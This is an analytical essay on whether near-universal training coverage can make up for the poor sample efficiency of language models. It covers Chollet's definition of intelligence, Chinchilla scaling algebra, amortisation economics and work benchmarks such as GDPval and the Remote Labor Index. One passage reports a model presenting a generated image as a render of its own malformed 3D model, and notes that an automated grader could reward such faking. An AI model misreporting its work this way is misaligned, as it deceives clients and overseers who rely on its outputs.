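# Near-universal training coverage as a substitute for efficient learning

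## What is learning efficiency, and how could training coverage replace it?

Learning efficiency describes how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Machine learning researchers usually call this sample efficiency. A child who uses a new word correctly after hearing it twice is more sample-efficient than a program that needs ten thousand examples to use the word equally well.

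The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants are slow learners in this sense. Each is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The model attempts simulated tasks, called RL environments, such as repairing a faulty program, and each attempt is graded by an automatic test or against a written rubric. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. A model can still learn a task from material in the current session, which is called in-context learning, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, remains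 mostly a research aim.

A slow learner may have little left to learn if its training already included nearly everything. Training coverage is the share of the tasks a system will meet that its training data or practice tasks already represent. When coverage is high, most requests are in distribution, meaning they resemble the training data closely enough for learned patterns to apply. The others are out of distribution. High coverage is hard to reach and to keep for two reasons. Tasks have a long tail, meaning that very many of them are individually rare but together common. The situations a system meets in use can also differ from those in its training, which researchers call distribution shift. Meta-learning, which is training on so many tasks that the system becomes better at learning new ones, could blur the contrast between coverage and efficiency.

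### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Chollet argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure skill at chess, Go or video games instead, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by adding prior knowledge or training data, without making it learn more efficiently.

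He defines these terms using the lengths of computer programs. S is the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and H(S) is its length. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X. If X contains most of the information needed to produce S, H(S | X) is small.

*Priors* are the fraction of S that the system already has before training starts, or [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S). The value ranges from 0, for a system that starts with nothing relevant, to 1, for a system that starts with the answer. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing, so building an encyclopaedia into the system would barely raise the value for juggling.

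*Experience* is the relevant and new information that reaches the system during training, again as a fraction of H(S). Chollet adds up, step by step, how much a perfect learner in the system's current state could get from the new data. A slow learner's state barely changes after a lesson, so the same lesson counts again when it is repeated. A learner that needs a hundred steps to master a course therefore has all hundred counted as experience, while one that masters it in ten has only those ten counted.

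*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of S that one cannot get from the training situations and the system's starting knowledge. It depends on how much the shortest program that does perfectly in training must be edited to work on the test. In Chollet's example, the training data are two labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", so a very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero". That rule fails on a new point at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both old points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

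*Scope* is the set of tasks over which learning efficiency is measured, each weighted by how much one values skill at it. Chollet argues that no intelligence, including human intelligence, is universal. For example, people are almost optimal at finding short routes through a modest number of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible algorithms at finding the longest route.

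Put together, and simplified a little, the measure is:

intelligence over a scope = average over tasks of [ value × skill × expected ( generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ) ]

Suppose two systems reach equal skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.5, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The second learns so little from each lesson that it needs experience of 50, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 50), or about 0.012. Because their skill is equal, a user who sees only the finished systems could not tell which one learned more efficiently.

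This is what Chollet means by buying skill. Developers can write the knowledge in by hand, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or they can add training data. He describes a table that stores situations, each with a good response. Given a new situation, it returns the response to the most similar stored one. How far the table generalises depends only on the similarity measure, so adding data doesn't make it generalise further. Yet it could "solve" any video game that can supply unlimited data, because developers could sample the game densely and store a good move for every situation.

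Coverage lowers the score in two ways. More training adds experience to the denominator. Also, the more fully the training situations include the test situations, the less the training solution has to change, which pushes the numerator towards zero. A system with complete coverage of some scope would therefore have almost no intelligence there, however skilled it was. This conclusion follows from Chollet's definition, not from evidence about machines, and he offers that definition as one useful choice among several, meant to steer research.

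In people, skill and learning ability go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and that learning is evidence of a more general ability. The same inference fails for a machine that gained its skill another way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which describes the puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, applies his idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defining it as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. A popular rival definition is a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which ARC Prize calls a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. The two definitions conflict only for a machine with very broad training coverage and poor learning efficiency, which would meet the 'economic' definition but not ARC Prize's.

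### What kind of data buys coverage

A developer can add data without adding coverage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether data shortages could hold back very fast AI progress, distinguishes three things a developer can be short of. Data quantity is more of what the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles or programming environments of the same difficulty. Data quality is the same skills shown at a higher level, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Data coverage concerns knowledge and skills that are missing from the dataset entirely.

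The essay's examples of missing coverage include how to operate machines in a factory and, less obviously, a step-by-step record of someone building a financial model in Excel. Earlier data contained only finished models, so counting topics would overstate training coverage.

Forethought also suspects that weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation are linked, since both lead to poor performance where data is scarce. If so, a gap in training coverage would reduce an inefficient learner's performance more than a person's, because the learner generalises poorly to the missing cases and also learns little from the few examples it has.

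### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares how much language people and AI models learn from. A person hears and reads roughly 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood, on the generous assumption of about 15 hours a day for 18 years. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel describes the difference as "close to a million fold", which would take 200 trillion tokens. Counting each token as a whole word slightly overstates these ratios, but a factor of two doesn't matter for this comparison.

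The difference continues after the initial training on text. A student might work a textbook problem once or twice, while a common RL method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and credits most of the progress to wider and better data.

One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of the initial training over billions of years, so counting the words a person encounters in a lifetime leaves out nearly all of the training. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold trained weights. It is about 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2 per cent coding for proteins, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process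 and good signals to learn from. Chollet had earlier made the related point that natural selection is a very low-bandwidth channel, which can encode in the genes only what stays stable over very long periods.

But a prior can have a large effect even if it takes few bytes to encode. Chollet holds that people are born assuming that the world consists of lasting objects, that some of these objects are agents with goals, and that small numbers and spatial relations behave in certain ways. He regards such assumptions as the source of human efficiency. So the genome argument rules out large-scale inherited knowledge, but not a few inherited assumptions that make learning more efficient. Patel's second reply seems to me stronger than his first because it does not depend on claims about infants.

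An educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, but a model still needs a large number of expert examples for each new skill, even after being trained on text.

The other common objection is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that all the senses together would supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total were 10 to 100 billion, the 10 to 100 trillion tokens used in training would be 100 to 10,000 times as many. He answers that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that a deaf person who relies on signing and reading takes in well under 200 million words. This shows that no single one of these senses is essential, but a deaf child still has sight and touch, so it doesn't show that a mind could do without all of them. The gap could therefore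 be anywhere from a few hundred times to several hundred thousand.

### Whether larger models could close it

Larger models need less data to reach the same result, and the brain is larger than current models. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) with perhaps 5 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) in a frontier model. He argues that making models ten or a hundred times larger would still not give them human efficiency, because even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed only about tenfold. A few lines of algebra are enough to check this estimate.

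The starting point is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained on the strength of it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting the next token of unseen text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lower limit on error for any model. The term with N is the error added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error added by limited training data. The other letters are constants from the fit.

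Training takes an amount of computation C of about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model must make do with fewer tokens. To find the best split, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out, one substitutes D = C/(6N) into the law, differentiates with respect to N and sets the result to zero. That gives:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At this compute-optimal point the size penalty equals β/α times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now let N go to infinity. The size penalty vanishes, and the model can afford a larger data penalty, hence fewer tokens D′, for the same error:

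B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, and so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving does not depend on the budget or on A, B or E. With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, it is 1.84 to the power 3.51, or about 8.5-fold.

Those constants have a known fault. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected fit implies a ratio of 20, and its exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.1-fold. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses a different collection of text and sets the two exponents equal, which reduces the formula to 2^(1/β), or about 7.2 for an exponent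 of 0.35. If anything, Patel's "factor of ~10" slightly overstates the advantage of large models.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large version would still need 165 to 200 billion tokens to match its performance, or 800 to 1,000 times what a person hears and reads.

Patel's tenfold limit assumes compute-optimal training, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheap to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the size penalty far outweighs the data penalty, and the same algebra gives a data saving of roughly 80-fold with the original constants and 170-fold with the corrected ones. These savings exceed Patel's limit, but 90 to 190 billion tokens would still be necessary.

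It is unclear how far the law can be trusted at infinite size. The runs behind it went up to about 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions worsen as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grows. The law also assumes that size and data contribute separately. *Skaling* (2026) tests a form in which they interact. On one set of runs, its error for models larger than the fitted ones was about a third of the Chinchilla law's (0.47 against 1.48), although the two were nearly level on the farthest extrapolations. If the terms interact, the 8.5 will change. The work of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a weak hint about the direction. The corrected law fitted badly only for five runs with very little data for their size, and those runs did worse than expected. A giant model trained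 on a human-sized amount of data would also have very little data for its size. The hint is weak because nobody knows why the five runs did badly.

A larger omission is that L measures how well a model predicts text, not how many examples a trained model needs to pick up a new task within a session or how much practice RL requires. A modest drop in L could make a large difference to either. The law also holds the learning method fixed, so it is good evidence that size alone will not bring this way of training to human efficiency, but it doesn't show what a different method could do.

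### Coverage without any learning

If learning efficiency stays low, training coverage has to make up for it. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case, a hypothetical machine that relies on coverage alone. Block used it to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The machine stores every possible hour-long conversation in which one party talks sensibly throughout. When a human types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each further remark, it narrows the list to the conversations that match so far and repeats the process. It would converse as well as a person for an hour only by looking up replies.

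Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He didn't require that processing to be human, and thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny Martians intelligence if they turned out to reason by quite different mechanisms. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. For the practical question, this dispute matters less than Block's assumption that the table's replies are as good as a person's within its hour.

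Nobody could build this list. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^20 = 10^60 different 20-word strings, several billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Most are gibberish, but if only one in 10^20 made sense, 10^40 would remain, and that counts only one remark in an hour-long conversation. A training set of 100 trillion (10^14) tokens would cover one part in 10^26 of those remarks, even if every token were a complete remark.

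Any real system that converses on a wide range of topics must therefore respond well to strings that nobody stored, and to that extent it must generalise. Near-universal coverage can only mean coverage of nearly all kinds of task, with examples close enough together for the network to interpolate between them. How close they must be determines how many examples are needed, and whether providing them is feasible.

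### Why the distinction matters

Defining intelligence as efficient learning does not imply that systems that learn a hundred or even a hundred thousand times less efficiently than people will have limited effects. Chollet's measure ranks learners by how efficiently they acquire skills, but an employer, a patient or a rival cares about the skills themselves. Patel, who emphasises the inefficiency more than most, still expects AI to create enormous value in common office tasks, because the one-time training cost can be amortised, or spread over all later uses. Forethought goes further and expects AI systems to match human researchers at AI research while still needing far more data than a person to learn a new skill.

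Either of them could be wrong about how far coverage will extend. But poor learning implies small effects only if the most important tasks are ones that a developer could not have covered in training beforehand.

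## Is coverage enough for ordinary paid work?

The case for coverage looks strongest in office work, where very many people do similar things at a computer. It runs as follows:

1. Most paid tasks are common: thousands or millions of workers do nearly the same thing.
2. A developer can train a model on a common task in advance, by collecting examples of the work or by building an RL environment that grades attempts at it.
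3. The developer pays for that training once, and every copy of the model then has the skill.
4. The training cost per use is therefore small, even if the model needed thousands of times as many examples as a person, so poor learning efficiency need not matter for such work.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, made a bold version of this argument to Patel in May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas said that current algorithms were enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data, even if research progress stopped. Bricken expected this within five years, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". They reasoned that the salaries for this work are so large in total that teaching the tasks one at a time would still be profitable.

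Neither of them claimed that models learn efficiently. Douglas said there was no evidence that anyone could teach models as fast as people learn. He claimed that no task had yet proved too complex to teach, as long as the developer had a clean signal of success, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. He thought this explained why models had improved so much faster at software engineering than at other work, and he expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel. The second premise therefore depends on the developer being able to tell good work from bad reliably, many thousands of times.

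Douglas imagined training a model on recordings of "every screen in America". After learning to imitate the recorded work, the model could practise long tasks whose outcomes are easy to judge, such as running a website that stays up and people like.

### Paying once for every copy

The third premise relies on amortisation. Here is an example with invented numbers.

Suppose a new claims handler needs $2,000 of training to process one kind of insurance claim, handles 500 of them before changing jobs, and costs $40 in wages for each. Training adds $4 per claim, for a total of $44. A model needs $2 million of training to reach the same standard, a thousand times as much, and then costs $10 per claim to run and check. If all its copies together handle n claims, then:

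cost per claim = $2,000,000/n + $10

This comes to $12 per claim at a million claims, about a quarter of the human cost, and $2,010 per claim at a thousand. It equals the human cost at about 59,000 claims, where $2,000,000/n is $34.

Learning efficiency still determines how common a task must be before it is worth covering. If the model learned ten times less efficiently and its training cost $20 million, the break-even point would rise to about 590,000 claims. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise and on how much work is rare or specific to one workplace.

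Amortisation also affects how much teaching a developer can afford. Douglas compared giving a model detailed feedback on its reasoning to having PhD students grade mathematics students' work, which universities can afford for only a few students. Patel replied that teaching a model should make more economic sense, because the cost of teaching it a skill is spread across all its copies. Douglas partly agreed, but said that a company must split its money between human teaching and computation, and that in 2025 companies were spending far more on computation.

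### People inherit most of their skills too

A defender of coverage can also question the comparison with people by arguing that people depend on coverage too. An accountant doesn't invent double-entry bookkeeping but learns it from textbooks, teachers and colleagues, who got it from earlier generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people owe their abilities mainly to this kind of accumulated culture, and much less to individual cleverness. Bricken similarly said that someone editing a photo in Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a demonstration to imitate. On this view, culture serves as people's training coverage, because it passes on to each new person the skills that societies discovered slowly and with great effort.

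This is a good reason not to require a model to work everything out for itself, since ordinary jobs rarely require that of people. But people still learn more efficiently. The new Photoshop user may need only one demonstration, while a model may need thousands of graded attempts. Culture explains where the solutions came from, but not why a person needs so few examples to learn one. Someone also had to devise bookkeeping without examples to copy.

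Another way to lower the standard is to deny that human intelligence is general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, who is good compared with other people but far worse than a program on an ordinary computer.

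Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

If they are right, a system could be extremely useful without being general, which helps the case for coverage. But they want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, so near-universal coverage without fast learning would not meet their goal. They also favour specialised systems, arguing that a model covering many unrelated tasks has to divide its capacity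 among them.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel made the opposing case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay suppliers to build RL environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, and that AGI is not near if they won't. He noted that people don't go through a special training phase for every piece of software they might need.

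The obvious reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having each customer's copy learn it separately, even if the copies learn efficiently. In the insurance example, suppose 5,000 firms each spend $2,000 teaching the skill to a model that learns as efficiently as a person. Together they spend $10 million, five times the cost of training the inefficient model once. So the first half of the dilemma fails for skills that many firms need. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he argues that people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company and context, which models have no reliable way to pick up.

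The second half depends on what AGI means. In the same essay, Patel describes it as the ability to completely automate, say, 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Douglas and Bricken think developers could achieve something close to this by teaching models one task after another. Patel's dilemma assumes developers couldn't, so it can't be used as evidence against Douglas and Bricken's view.

He also considers the reply that companies need only train an AI researcher, which would then discover how to make models learn efficiently. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that teach this must expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. But a company that needs income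 this year would teach its models to make slides whatever it expected them to be able to learn in five years.

Some critics hold that no set of slowly learned skills, however large, is general intelligence. They argue that when we say a person has a skill, we also mean that the person can adjust when the work changes. A model with fixed weights may match the person on today's version of a task and fail on next year's. This is partly a dispute about definitions, which an employer has no reason to care about, and the critics are right on Chollet's definition. An employer does have reason to care about the critics' prediction that the work will change faster than developers can retrain the model.

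By 2026, Patel had conceded much of the argument about common tasks. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he wrote that developers can bring such tasks into the training distribution "quite easily". He imagined a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would be near retirement by the end and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI model doesn't retire and can work on many projects at once.

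Patel concedes that such tasks can be automated, but he still doubts that jobs consist only of them. Some do, and he notes that bank tellers and travel agents lost work to automation long before modern AI. But he thinks software engineers deal every day with problems far from the training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote. This is consistent with his earlier claim that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job.

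### Tasks and whole projects

Two tests of paid work let us check some of this. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute over 5 per cent of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the files needed to do them. Other experts compared unlabelled work from a model and a professional, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

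*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests models on finished projects collected mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. A model gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

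| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing | 240 projects, many involving 3D models, video, audio or design |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score, November 2026 | no comparable figure | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

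*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) is the source of the February scores. The 74 per cent consists of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than the model's predecessor. That gain alone doesn't show how close the model came to professional standard.

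The November Remote Labor Index score comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report that cites the public leaderboard of 10 November. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21 per cent, so the record depends heavily on one system.

In February, then, AI appeared to have nearly caught up with professionals on the first test but to have barely started on the second. One possible explanation is that errors accumulate. If a project had eleven parts and a model had an independent 74 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole project correctly only about 4 per cent of the time (0.74^11).

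However, if this explanation is right, models should fail more often on longer projects, which presumably have more parts. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the projects by how long they took a professional, success stayed level or rose slightly with length. On GDPval, success fell with length. Models still fail at some work that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a game. They also finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

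The kind of work therefore probably matters more than its length. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, for which models have had the most training data. A typical Remote Labor Index project has many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a floor plan and several views of the same house. When the index launched, evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the AI deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when this meant closely inspecting something visual or interactive.

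This weakness also makes the second premise harder to satisfy. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened a project's files and assessed whether a client would accept them. After its researchers tuned the judge to match human judgements of earlier models, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and presented an attractive picture from an image generator as a render of it. If a developer used such a judge to grade work in an RL environment, the model could earn reward for faking. So even a very common task can be hard to cover, because nobody has an inexpensive way to recognise good work.

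Both tests also leave out much of what makes a job harder than a task. In each, the model receives everything it needs at the start and submits its work once. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, so the model had to work out where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the context. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. For reasons like these, Brand and Burnham expect that even models with top scores would change jobs more than replace them, with workers spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

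Checking is expensive, and amortisation doesn't reduce its cost. On 220 of the GDPval tasks, the professional's time cost $361 on average and an expert's review of the model's work cost $86. Running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents. Suppose the professional reviews the output and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough. If w is the share of tasks where the output is good enough, then:

expected cost = $0.76 + $86 + (1 − w) × $361

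GPT-5's w was 39 per cent, which gives a cost of about $307, a saving of only 15 per cent. Even if w were 100 per cent, the cost would be $87, or about a quarter of the professional's. To save more, an employer would have to review faster or stop reviewing some of the work, which is risky while some errors are severe. When experts graded the tasks GPT-5 lost, they rated about 3 per cent of its failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The formula doesn't include the cost of such mistakes.

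Still, the rise in the Remote Labor Index supports Douglas and Bricken's view. In about thirteen months, the best result went from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99, even though models' weights still normally stay fixed in use. Part of the rise came from better test conditions. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, models at first had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, professional software, a second agent to criticise their drafts, and $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. But better conditions probably don't explain the whole rise. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 per cent of the projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent, both using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Fable had the larger budget because it costs more per token, and the Center for AI Safety set both limits so that not too many projects would reach them.

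It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to coverage, because AI companies don't publish how many of their practice tasks resemble these projects. If companies taught models one skill at a time, we might expect sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps in over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and found little sign of them. Models improved steadily across the whole range of tasks. That could mean that training on some tasks helps with others, or only that companies train on very many tasks at once.

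Models are also still weak at some valuable expert work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them in eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 per cent. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) The researchers chose the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, and left out industries such as insurance and real estate. The low score is therefore not evidence against the claim about ordinary paid work, but it suggests that models still can't do some of the best-paid tasks.

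### What AI revenue can show

In his December 2025 essay, Patel also wrote that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about ten thousand times smaller. He took this as a sign that models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

The wage figure of "tens of trillions" is plausible, since GDPval's 44 occupations alone earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. But the ten-thousandfold gap between wages and revenue is too large. It would put revenue at $2 billion, even taking wages at the low end of $20 trillion. *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives ten times that for OpenAI alone, so the gap was about three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote.

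The gap has narrowed since. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion. That is about 1/150 of $20 trillion, or 1/370 of wages if those are taken as $50 trillion instead. Annualised figures project a recent period over a full year, so they exceed what fast-growing companies actually earned in the past twelve months.

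Even a correct ratio of revenue to wages would be a poor measure of how much work AI can do, because revenue depends on price. GPT-5's running cost of 76 cents is 474 times less than the $361 that a professional's time cost. If models did all of the world's knowledge work and companies charged only that running cost, $20 trillion of wages would become about $42 billion of revenue. The two companies reportedly earn more than three times that already, though AI clearly doesn't do all knowledge work, so the ratio can't measure the share that it does. Newer models can cost far more to run. At Fable 5's limit of $150 for a project that cost $633 on average, the gap would be only about fourfold. Competition also pushes prices down towards running costs, which leaves more of the value with customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting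 $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

Some revenue also comes from people who use AI for private purposes or to do more work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Spending on AI can evidently grow alongside spending on human labour.

People also disagree about how quickly firms would buy capable AI. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so revenue would lag behind what models can do. Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope". He argues that firms hire skilled people all the time, and that a model as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new hire because it could read a company's files in minutes and the firm could copy one that had already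 worked well. His comparison is fair for a model that can fully replace a worker. But with a system that handles only common tasks, a firm first has to separate those tasks from the rest of the job and arrange for someone to check the results, which takes time even when the model does its part well.

Revenue also can't show whether a model can do a job because of training coverage or learning. A client pays the same for a valuation workbook whether the model practised on thousands of similar ones in training or worked out the method from the files it was given.

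## How many tasks are there, and what does it cost to cover them?

The closest thing to an official count of work tasks comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In August 2026, O*NET's *Task Statements* listed 18,838 tasks, each tied to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) counts 923 occupations with detailed data, which gives an average of about 20 tasks per occupation.

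That is a short list for companies that train models on hundreds of thousands of practice problems, but its length depends on how finely the editors divided the work. One entry, for a kind of manager, begins "Supervise employees or subcontractors to ensure quality of work". A model might do this well for painters and badly for welders, or keep good records but fail to notice that a subcontractor is hiding a delay. O*NET also groups the same work into 2,087 "detailed work activities" (*GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*), each linked to several task statements, and into 332 "intermediate" ones (*GWAs to IWAs*). An older edition of O*NET's *Task Statements* had 19,259 entries, about 400 more than now, but the drop presumably doesn't mean that Americans do fewer things at work.

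Two people with the same job title may not do the same tasks. O*NET calls a task "core" if at least 67 per cent of respondents find it relevant and they rate it as important on average. Its "supplemental" tasks include some that fewer than 67 per cent find relevant.

The number of tasks that training must cover depends on the learner. Two pieces of work are one task if practice at one makes the model good enough at the other, so a model that generalises well has fewer tasks to learn than one that generalises badly. Driving, which is a single task in everyday speech, may be thousands of tasks for a machine. Nobody can count the tasks without knowing how far practice at one piece of work carries over to others.

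### The arithmetic of a long tail

Suppose, for illustration, that paid work consists of a million tasks and that a task's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common task then comes up half as often as the most common one, and the thousandth comes up a thousandth as often. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, but nobody has measured whether task frequencies do.

If training covers the n most common tasks, then:

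share of occurrences covered = H(n) / H(1,000,000), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

The most common 10,000 tasks make up 9.79/14.39, or 68 per cent, of everything people are asked to do. The most common 100,000 make up 84 per cent. Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks covered adds 16 percentage points, and reaching 99 per cent requires covering about 866,000 of the million tasks.

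A little evidence suggests that the curve is at least plausible near the top. Anthropic (2026) sorted a sample of conversations with its model Claude, from one week in February, by O*NET task. The ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of use on the consumer site and 33 per cent of use through the interface for software developers. A 1/rank law over O*NET's 18,838 tasks would give the top ten 28 per cent. But we can infer little about the tail from a top-ten share, and people bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, along with many questions that aren't work.

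If a job has 20 tasks, about the O*NET average, and training covers each independently with a probability of 84 per cent, the chance that it covers all 20 is 3 per cent (0.84^20). At 99 per cent per task, the chance is 82 per cent. Patel says that workers do a hundred things a day that need judgement or knowledge picked up on the job. Even if training covered 99 per cent of those, only 37 per cent of days would pass without something it hadn't covered (0.99^100).

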